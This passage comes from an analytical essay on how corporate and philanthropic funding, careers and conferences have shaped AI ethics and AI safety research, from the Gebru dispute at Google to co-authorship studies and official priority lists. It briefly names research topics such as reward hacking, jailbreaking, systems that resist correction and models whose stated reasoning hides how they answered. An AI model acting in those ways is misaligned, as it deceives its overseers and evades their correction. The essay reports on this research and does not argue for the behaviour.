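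Amazon had no say in which proposals won. But AIwire (2019) reported that this did little to reassure sceptics, who feared that technology companies had too much influence over what would count as fair AI. A company can benefit from a programme without choosing the winners, because the call determines which proposals are worth writing.

### Counting professors' ties to companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure company influence, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It recounts how cigarette makers began funding supposedly independent research in 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. Lawyers often controlled the money, and they refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and funded studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Historians know this because lawsuits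 later forced the companies to release internal documents.

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies, so they did not claim that the companies meant to influence academics. They argued that the companies' money would distort research regardless of anyone's intent.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" used professors' websites and CVs to trace links between computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and 14 companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. "Direct funding" meant that a professor had ever won a grant or award from one of these companies. "Any tie" also included company money for a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any past job with them, including consulting and internships. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between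 January 2015 and April 2020.

| Faculty whose funding was known | Direct funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With at least one ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97 per cent figure counts an old summer internship the same as a current research grant. It also leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics faculty, whose websites gave too little information. The share of all 49 with direct funding would be 39 per cent if none of those 16 had received any, and 71 per cent if all of them had. Journalists omitted some of this detail when they repeated the results. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, for example, gave the direct-funding figure as nearly 60 per cent of researchers at four universities, without mentioning that it applied only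 to ethics faculty with known funding.

The ethics faculty were no more likely to have had direct company funding than AI faculty in general, so companies may have been paying for AI expertise without any special interest in ethics. A larger share of the ethics faculty had company ties of any kind, but this difference is based on few people. The paper's school-by-school numbers for AI faculty also do not add up to its total.

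A tie to a company does not by itself show that anyone changed a research question. A professor might have chosen the subject before finding a sponsor, or might have taken money for unrelated work on computer chips. Abdalla and Abdalla did not record how large the grants were, whether they came before the ethics papers, or what the papers argued. Only one professor in the ethics group was known to have no tie, so they could hardly have compared researchers with and without ties. Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after a grant, or from comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out.

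Abdalla and Abdalla also examined workshops, where company employees could influence discussion more directly. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the companies. The exception was about finance, and its organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. This is good evidence that company researchers helped choose what people discussed, but it is less clear that they chose differently from academics with the same training.

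In "The Grey Hoodie Project," Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's. They acknowledged that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia, and that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have done more good than harm. They kept the comparison partly because it provoked a reaction. Academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, but took the possibility more seriously once they thought of tobacco.

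### Google's ethical AI team

Simonite reports that Google entered the field cautiously. Managers argued for months about whether to release the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning, which came out in 2016. Margaret Mitchell, who joined that year from Microsoft, chose to study software that detects smiles partly because smiles have pleasant associations. She still had to attend several meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

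Mitchell formed a small ethical AI team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as its co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had trained as an electrical engineer and had worked at Microsoft, where she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published Gender Shades. They found that commercial programs for detecting the gender of a face were almost perfect on white men but very inaccurate on Black women. They criticised Microsoft's own program, among others, and the company's research division put a newspaper article about the study on its homepage.

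At Google, the team introduced "model cards", short documents that describe where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud business adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media companies, while Amazon and Microsoft sold theirs for almost any use. The team recruited sociologists and anthropologists, and some members published papers urging AI researchers to learn from critical race theory.

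### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the ethics of large language models. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other colleagues. They called their paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because they thought such models repeat statistical patterns in language without understanding them.

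The paper reviewed other people's research and reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises four risks from a draft:

- **Cost:** training large models uses a lot of energy and favours rich organisations, while climate change does most harm to marginalised communities.
- **Data:** the training texts contain racist and sexist language, and there is too much text for anyone to document or check.
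- **Wasted effort:** companies profit from models that manipulate language well, so researchers neglect approaches that might achieve real understanding or need less data.
- **Deception:** fluent text can mislead people even when nobody intends it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

On energy, Gebru and her co-authors cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. Its highest estimate for a single model was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the lifetime emissions of five American cars. That figure was for a method of designing a model that uses an unusually large amount of computation. The study's estimate for one training run of BERT was about 0.65 tonnes. Google's later request for newer figures on efficiency was therefore reasonable, though authors can usually meet such a request by revising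 the paper.

### Two accounts of a departure

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper had already been submitted to the FAccT conference. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections but was not allowed to give her a copy. Gebru replied with six pages of questions and proposals.

On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. In that email she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the documents made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer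 and ended her employment at once.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's message to the mailing list and the explanation that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, sent to staff. The table combines these emails with what both sides said elsewhere.

| | Google's account | Gebru's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time for review | Reviewers needed two weeks, but the authors sent the paper a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting | She told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper and asked more than 30 researchers for comments |
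| Objections | The paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased | Nobody would say who had objected or discuss how to revise the paper |
| How she left | She resigned by setting conditions that Google would not meet | Google fired her, when she had asked to agree a leaving date after her holiday |
| Underlying cause | The paper fell below the company's standard, and her email was unsuitable for a manager | Racism, sexism and censorship |

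The accounts differ more over what the events meant than over what happened. Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". The request for formal review could also have come late even though Gebru warned the policy staff early.

Google's complaint about quality is the weakest part of its explanation. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information but never for how well they covered earlier work. The draft had 128 references, and Dean had told Gebru in October that he would learn from reading it. FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper.

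But censorship may not be the whole explanation. Other Google researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections. Gebru had repeatedly challenged executives over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI saw her as intruding on their territory. Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why.

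Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, and Google said she had removed confidential documents. Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit but did not withdraw his criticism of the paper.

### FAccT's sponsors and the founding of DAIR

"Stochastic Parrots" appeared at FAccT in March 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists its published authors as Bender, Gebru, the student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. The other three Google researchers named on the earlier draft are not listed.

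Shortly before the conference, its organisers suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run sponsorship, told VentureBeat that keeping Google that year would not be "in the best interests of the community". Gebru had helped found the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, so the organisers were judging how Google had treated two of their colleagues. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* quotes Ekstrand as calling the decision a pause while the organisers reconsidered their policy.

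The conference's leaders then asked for a review of whether to accept money only from foundations. In *Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) were to work out what that restriction would mean, or help develop clear rules if the community kept its corporate sponsors. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* still allows both corporate and foundation money. It says sponsors make the conference affordable for more people, but acknowledges that outside money raises concerns about the conference's independence.

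Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals and questioned whether they could keep accepting Google's sponsorship.

Gebru told Simonite that researchers needed more outside support so they would not have to choose between the US defence department and Google. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from foundations. She modelled it partly on her team at Google.

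### Suppressed findings

There is strong evidence that company money can suppress research by a company's own employees. Google ordered its employees to withdraw a paper or take their names off it, and three names were removed. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's technology. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Reuters report on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

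These cases come from one company over a short period, so they do not show how often companies resist research. Dean said that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, and Microsoft's response to Gender Shades shows that a company can tolerate embarrassing results. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, which would explain why a paper on language models met more resistance than a paper on smiles.

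There is much less evidence that companies suppress findings by university researchers they fund. Bender, who had a permanent university post, could speak to reporters and publish under her own name, though she worried about a "chilling effect" on others. FAccT has also continued to publish criticism of its sponsors' industry. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined companies' entanglement with the conference in a paper presented there. AIAL, a research group, says that at the 2026 conference it presented a study of how the AI industry captures its regulators.

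### Who gets hired

Companies affect who can make a career in AI ethics. Simonite found that jobs outside companies were scarcer and paid much less, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science. Few universities or charities could match the companies' data and computing power. This gives students a practical reason to learn the skills companies look for.

It is harder to show that companies select people for their opinions. Gebru is a counterexample, because Google hired her after Gender Shades and after she had signed a letter against its military work. She and Mitchell also persuaded executives to let them recruit social scientists. But the departures of both leaders within three months of each other may have discouraged critics from applying, and so affected the field more than any hiring rule.

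Some critics also refuse company money, as Stark did, which leaves the grant to an applicant who may be less troubled by it. This could make company-funded research milder even if no company ever rejected a critic. Records of who applied, who received offers and who declined them would help separate these explanations, but companies rarely publish such records.

### Technical fixes

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company funding favours work that treats fairness as a technical problem. The motive is plausible, since a company can sell a less biased product but earns nothing from a finding that it should not build the product. The joint programme with Amazon fits this argument. NSF wrote in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that framing questions around real data and systems would help technology companies apply the results quickly. A study of whether a police force should use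 face recognition would be harder for those companies to apply.

This is nevertheless the hardest of the three effects to demonstrate. Formal definitions of fairness were central to the field by 2014, five years before the programme with Amazon began, and the training of the researchers who wrote them explains well why they chose that approach. The dates don't rule out company influence altogether, because IBM and Microsoft employed several of those researchers. But papers in law and the social sciences became more common at FAccT while companies were sponsoring it, and Google's own team published some of the field's broader criticism.

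Researchers who study power describe a subtler obstacle, resistance from peer reviewers. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a collection of papers on AI and power, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that many of their contributors had struggled to get published. Metcalf recalled reviewers objecting that a paper named power or seemed too negative about the research community. The editors had sought out papers that had not found a publisher, so their experience cannot show how common such rejections are. They blame the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists for the reviewers' habits, but that would need separate evidence.

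### Foundation money in 2025 and 2026

NSF made the final awards in its programme with Amazon in 2022, worth up to $9.5 million, and had archived the programme by 2026. The largest new commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations led by the Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a coalition that planned to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names five subjects: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

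Humanity AI's $500 million total is more than 18 times the size of the 2017 fund, but the two are not directly comparable because much of Humanity AI's work is in the arts, schools and journalism, and its total includes grants that members make separately. The shared fund is much smaller so far. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that in May 2026 the fund gave $500,000 each to ten organisations, including DAIR and AI Now, and $3 million to a project led by the research institute Data & Society on how communities can influence AI. Another $10 million was for an open competition.

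One of the ten organisations was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had helped to found in 2016. Abdalla and Abdalla had cited it as an example of companies using the good reputation of universities and charities. The human rights group Access Now had left, saying the Partnership did not change how its member companies behaved. Several of Humanity AI's funders, including the Omidyar Network and the Packard and Kapor foundations, also got their money from the technology industry.

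Foundations have their own preferences. In its open competition, Humanity AI (2026) invited US nonprofits to propose community-led projects, but only on education, labour and the economy, or the humanities and arts. A group that wanted to study policing would have needed other funding. Humanity AI also gave priority to projects using models that anyone can download over projects using a company's private models. This may reduce researchers' dependence on a few companies, but it is still a funder's judgement about how they should work.

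Company-linked funding has also continued. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, more than six times what Humanity AI's shared fund had awarded in May. The foundation oversees OpenAI, but it lets recipients use any company's AI or none. It chose groups that provide local services, art and journalism, to help them explore uses of AI. It did not ask them to research AI's harms.

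## How far the early choices still shape research

Most people who now work on AI safety or AI ethics started after the early agendas came out. The 93 researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed in 2026 had an average of 4.4 years of experience in the area, so a typical respondent started in about 2021 or 2022. If the agendas of 2005 to 2018 still affect what these researchers study, they must have learned the questions from older colleagues, advisers, funders or conferences.

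### How newcomers learn what to study

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, and they published the results in 2024. In the study's abstract, in Princeton SPIA's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, they argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

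Ahmed described the work on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began with the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, to find out who did AI safety work. They also studied 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation associated with effective altruism, and interviewed people about their daily work on alignment. Most members of the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

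80,000 Hours advised people to choose problems that were important, tractable and neglected, the same criteria Open Philanthropy used to choose causes. When Ahmed's team started, the site's case for AI safety was partly that many people worked on AI ethics and almost nobody worked on existential risk. Ahmed thinks this is no longer true. Such advice goes out of date when enough people follow it, but someone who has spent four years on a doctorate can't easily switch to whatever has become neglected since.

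Newcomers learn more specific questions through fellowships and forums. Fellowships such as MATS pair them with established researchers for a few months, and a fellow's first project usually comes from the mentor's existing work. Ahmed found that people also posted research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. This gets a new idea into use within weeks, but the readers who judge whether it is worth pursuing already share most of the author's assumptions. Transformer suggests that by building "their own intellectual ecosystem", these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

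Forecasts affect which problems researchers choose because they change how long a project can take and still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theoretical project takes 15 years and is worth 3, an experiment takes three years and is worth 1, and neither helps if very advanced AI arrives first. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of arrival within 15 years and a 2 per cent chance within three will value the theory at 2.7 (3 × 0.9) and the experiment at 0.98. Someone who puts the chances at 80 and 20 per cent will value them at 0.6 and 0.8, and choose the experiment. The two could still agree about which problem is deeper. Karnofsky reasoned in the same way in 2016 when he favoured current methods.

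Prize competitions spread a funder's questions to people who never apply for a grant. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the FTX Future Fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, had led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI six years earlier. The competition invited disagreement and a sceptic could have won it, but even sceptics had to spend their time on the fund's question.

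The study by Ahmed and her colleagues describes these routes well but gives less evidence of how much each one matters. It doesn't measure, for example, how many people changed subject because of a job board or a prize. Because it starts from one donor, it favours people close to effective altruism over others, such as professors of software verification who took a Future of Life Institute grant and went back to their departments. Ahmed had also worked at AI Now and is openly critical of the community. She thinks its members can rarely point to a measurable improvement in safety, but she described most of her interviewees as very earnest and said that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

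Nobody has made a comparable study of AI ethics. Researchers in that field have their own reading lists and mentors, but conferences and shared datasets have left the clearest record. A conference track determines which specialists review a paper, so authors have a reason to write for those specialists. Datasets have a similar effect, because researchers with a new method for making classifiers fairer have to test it on the data that earlier methods used in order to compare results. This helps explain why COMPAS and German Credit kept appearing at FAccT long after researchers knew their faults. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the broader point about both communities that a field's boundary becomes harder to move once journals, conferences and funders adopt a definition of the field.

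Early methods also persist. Training on human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues made practical in 2017, involves thousands of human judgements. But Bo and colleagues point out that it uses people to supply a training signal and does not study them. Some of the technical researchers they interviewed were unhappy with this habit, and one complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Survey respondents said the main obstacles to research on people were lack of time, money and access to participants, and many described tensions with mentors or institutions. Most of the 17 interviewees had some experience of such research, so their complaints probably overstate how widespread the dissatisfaction is.

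### Counting collaborations

If the early agendas had permanently separated the two communities, their members should still write mostly with people from their own community. Roytburg and Miller tested this on papers from twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025: nine general ones on machine learning and language, two on ethics, and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove papers about other topics, leaving 6,442.

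Each paper then received a score:

score = safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms)

A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller called a paper purely safety if it scored 1, purely ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They classified authors the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers. They then drew a network of every author with at least two papers.

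| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| 4,564 authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The paper's main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links join two people from the same community, a measure called homophily. The paper describes these links as joining authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But just over half the authors in the network work on both, and it is not clear how the calculation counted them.

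In the published figures, 73.5 per cent of the links that involve a safety researcher go to another safety researcher, and 68.2 per cent of the links that involve an ethics researcher go to another ethics researcher. The overall homophily, the share of all links that stay within one community, is higher at 83.1 per cent because a link between the communities counts once in the total but lowers both of the separate figures. For every 100 links between the communities, the separate figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That gives an overall homophily of (277 + 214) ÷ 591, which matches the published 83.1 per cent and so leaves no room for links to a third, mixed group.

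The 100 links between the communities also can't be between "pure" authors. A paper written by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would count towards both their scores, so at least one of them would no longer be pure. The calculation must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one community, presumably the one they leaned towards. So the finding is that people who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean the same way, and likewise for ethics.

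That is still a marked division, since about 51 per cent of links would have stayed within a community if everyone had kept the same number of links but chosen partners at random. But some of the gap between 51 and 83 per cent is automatic, because the method counts joint papers when it labels people, which makes co-authors look alike. For example, if two people have two papers each, including one they wrote together about reward hacking, neither can be classed as purely an ethics researcher. Labelling people by the papers they wrote separately would show how much of the preference for partners from the same community is real.

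The claim that a few people hold the communities together is weaker. Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the underlying results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authorship between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4 per cent. A small number of very prolific people therefore seem to hold the whole network together, and removing them would also cut off many researchers from colleagues in their own community.

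Distances in the network show a similar pattern. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and others is no longer statistically significant.

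The 51 per cent share of mixed authors does not prove that the communities have merged. The safety list contains "explainability" and the ethics list contains "transparency", so one paper about explaining loan decisions can be enough to class its author as mixed. Only 9.5 per cent of papers use both vocabularies, so many people seem to have contributed to both subjects without often combining them.

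The study can't show that the early agendas caused the pattern, since its data start in 2020 and leave out the preprints and forum posts where much safety research appears. But its method is a small example of an early agenda persisting. Roytburg and Miller consulted surveys organised around the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to choose their safety terms, so the study is more likely to count work as safety research if it resembles that 2016 list.

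Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments keep the communities apart. Critics of AI safety say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics say that its recommendations are too vague for engineers to implement. The first argument is more convincing about attention than about money. Open Philanthropy probably would not have funded AI Now even if it had never heard of superintelligence. But as Ahmed told Overthink, legislators have limited time, and the hours they spend on speculative weapons leave fewer for ordinary regulation. The second argument doesn't fit the fairness workshops, whose members turned fairness into equations so readily that their colleagues objected.

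### What the two communities write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where they came from and compared their contents, whereas Roytburg and Miller sorted people by vocabulary and measured who wrote with whom. One version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study covers 3,550 papers (1,770 on ethics and 1,780 on safety), and another covers 3,555.

The two drew up lists of 60 risks that ethics researchers study and 56 that safety researchers study. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks from its own community's list. A second round allowed risks from either list, which revealed papers that would also have fit the other community. They did the same for remedies.

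Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one community's work. Ethics researchers wrote about the use of algorithms to manage workers, environmental damage, data collection without consent, and what people can do about an unfavorable decision. Safety researchers wrote about outsiders who tamper with the rewards a system learns from, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected in designing a system or study, while safety researchers hardly ever did.

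Other subjects appeared on both sides, though researchers usually wanted different things from them.

| Shared subject | What ethics researchers mostly ask | What safety researchers mostly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a system | Can people understand a decision and hold someone to account when it is wrong? | Can developers understand a model well enough to prevent failures? |
| Tests and benchmarks | Are the results fair to different groups? | Is the system robust, controllable and hard to misuse? |
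| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | How can developers keep a system reliable throughout its life? |
| Training data | Where did the data come from, and is it private, copyrighted or abusive? | What does a model memorise, and what does it generalise? |
| Changing conditions | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does an accurate system stay accurate? |

AI ethics and AI safety researchers ask different questions about AI but use some of the same tools. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both communities use autoencoders, networks that learn to describe data by a set of features. Ethics researchers used them to study bias in what a model had learned, and safety researchers to find recognisable concepts inside a model.

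Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where each was published, which creates part of the division they found. A paper on tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT and as safety if it came from Anthropic's website. The 35 groups they added on the safety side include OpenAI, Meta and Google Research, so some of the contrast may be between companies and universities. They also left out general conferences, where many ethics papers appear. Of the 2,959 purely ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller found, at most 1,349 can have come from the two ethics conferences, so more than half must have appeared at general ones.

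These choices don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. Sorting papers by venue exaggerates differences because each conference has its usual subjects and phrases. But some of the overlap might come from the same people publishing in two places, which would be weak evidence that the communities had learned from each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the safety and ethics papers were each year. The two groups of papers grew more alike, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose sound the same. Another likely cause is that both communities now study chatbots. In 2016 safety researchers were training agents on Atari games while ethics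 researchers were analysing risk scores for defendants, so they had little reason to use the same words.

### From the early lists to the official ones

Governments now help write lists of research priorities, and these borrow heavily from earlier ones. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organisers had compiled the draft from the International AI Safety Report, which many governments supported, and from the agendas of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the US standards agency NIST and several groups of researchers. They then revised it after several rounds of comments, aiming to record points of broad agreement.

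The Singapore list has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. The second part distinguishes between specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does so. The Puerto Rico priorities of 2015 had made the same distinction under the names "validity" and "verification", and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped draft those priorities, also helped lead the work in Singapore. Adding a topic is easier than dropping one when a hundred people are seeking consensus, and the Singapore list, like its predecessor, is broad.

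The table tracks the main early problems up to about 2025, using Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's categories, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals and the official lists.

| Early problem | Who listed it | Position by about 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rules for machines | Machine ethics, 2005 | Both communities study how systems can learn people's values and preferences | Renamed, with a new method |
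| Decision theory for ideal agents | MIRI, 2014 | A small theoretical category, absent from Open Philanthropy's 21 topics | Nearly vanished as a share of safety papers |
| Systems that accept correction | MIRI, 2014; Puerto Rico, 2015 | Still studied as "corrigibility", alongside ways to contain systems that resist | Survived |
| Proving that software meets its specification | AAAI panel, 2009; Puerto Rico, 2015 | Part of the Singapore list | Survived |
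| Reward hacking | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Common in safety papers and one of Open Philanthropy's topics | Survived and grew |
| Scalable oversight | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | A standard category of safety research | Survived |
| Safe exploration | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Still common in reinforcement learning, though the 2021 successor gave it no heading | Survived in one specialty |
| Side effects | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Folded into alignment in the 2021 list; also a category among the ethics papers | Absorbed |
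| Distributional shift | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Studied by both communities | Survived and spread |
| Statistical fairness | Fairness workshops, 2014 | Part of the largest group of remedies in ethics papers, but designing fairer systems is a small part of FAccT | Survived with a smaller share |
| Jobs and wages | Puerto Rico, 2015; AI Now, 2016 | Ethics researchers study current effects in far more detail than safety researchers do | Moved mostly to ethics |
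| Health | AI Now, 2016 | One area of application among many | Absorbed |

Most of the early problems that researchers still study also occur in language models. A language model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, or face unfamiliar inputs, just as a simulated robot could. Safe exploration applies less well, because a model that learns from text does much of its learning without taking actions. Newer research topics also reflect changes in the technology. No early list included jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its rules) or reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Ethics researchers have added data labelers' working conditions, as AI Now urged in 2018, and models' energy use.

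A problem can appear on both an old and a new list without one list having influenced the other. Developers would have discovered reward hacking without a research agenda, for example, because it occurs in their products. Influence is more likely when the problem's name and framing also survive. Researchers still use "scalable oversight" for the problem Amodei and colleagues described, and the phrase is unusual enough that they are unlikely to have coined it twice.

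The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project revives a discarded approach in a new form. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and invited proposals from specialists in computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, as well as machine learning. MIRI had tried to recruit mathematicians in 2013 with problems about ideal reasoners. The Alignment Project is aimed at some of the same kinds of people, but mainly to find guarantees for systems that learn from data. One line of work behind it is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, proposed that method with Christiano and Amodei in 2018 and brought it with him to the institute.

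Roytburg and Miller argue that official documents reproduce the old division, because safety reports largely neglect bias while ethics guidelines offer few technical solutions. This is too harsh on the International AI Safety Report, which has sections on bias, privacy and jobs. Its contributors include Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who were on the Puerto Rico programme; Ed Felten, who announced the White House workshops; and Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the critical reply to "Concrete Problems". The criticism fits the Singapore list better, which is explicitly about safety and drew mainly on safety agendas.

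*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, had contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes, the EU AI Office and India's information technology ministry. By contrast, 73 of the 77 guests in Puerto Rico had come from universities, companies and catastrophic-risk organisations. There was also some continuity, since the contributors included Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 successor to "Concrete Problems", and two people from the Partnership on AI.

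### When the money changed

Large changes in funding should show how much of this persistence depends on donors. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to his announcement of the prizes, saying they were very unlikely to be paid. He encouraged entrants to save their work for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

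AI safety as a whole did not decline after the collapse, and Ahmed described it then as very well funded. If the fund's money had been sustaining certain subjects, those subjects should have declined. Organisations that had expected grants did suffer, and some had to look for other donors or return money.

However, this is poor evidence that money doesn't matter. The fund had operated for only nine months, too short for many research groups to form around it. Open Philanthropy, which had similar priorities and some of the fund's former staff in its network, was still there, and the essay contest shows how directly one donor could take over another's question. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and it created so much interest that any loss caused by the missing grants would be hard to see.

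Timelines of the field do not settle the matter either, because a dip in the yearly number of grants, new organisations or papers is hard to interpret. Recent events are easier to find than old ones, so the counts partly reflect what the compiler could find. Papers also lag behind grants by a year or more, and names change. A fall in papers on "reward modelling" could mean that researchers had stopped this work, or that they now called it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

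Government funding offers another test of whether philanthropists' tastes alone kept the safety agenda going. Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023, which became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up institutes of their own. Governments answer to voters and security services instead of to a few wealthy donors, so if those donors' tastes had been the agenda's only support, government money should have taken research elsewhere.

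Governments have changed the research agenda to some extent. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and help with chemical or biological weapons. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Deliberate misuse, which "Concrete Problems" left out, is now central to what governments fund. But the paper's 2021 successor had already included misuse, so governments expanded a topic that researchers had proposed.

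Government funding has also been less independent of the earlier donors than it looks. Ahmed told Overthink that the safety community's philanthropies had helped to create a $20 million pool of grants at the US National Science Foundation. The agency had also planned with Amazon to spend about the same amount on fairness research. In both cases, a partner with its own interest in the subject helped the agency decide that the subject deserved a programme.

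The new institutes also needed staff who understood advanced AI, and they hired from the existing community. In 2024 the American institute chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had attended MIRI's first workshop in 2012, co-written "Concrete Problems" in 2016 and advised Open Philanthropy on which research to support.
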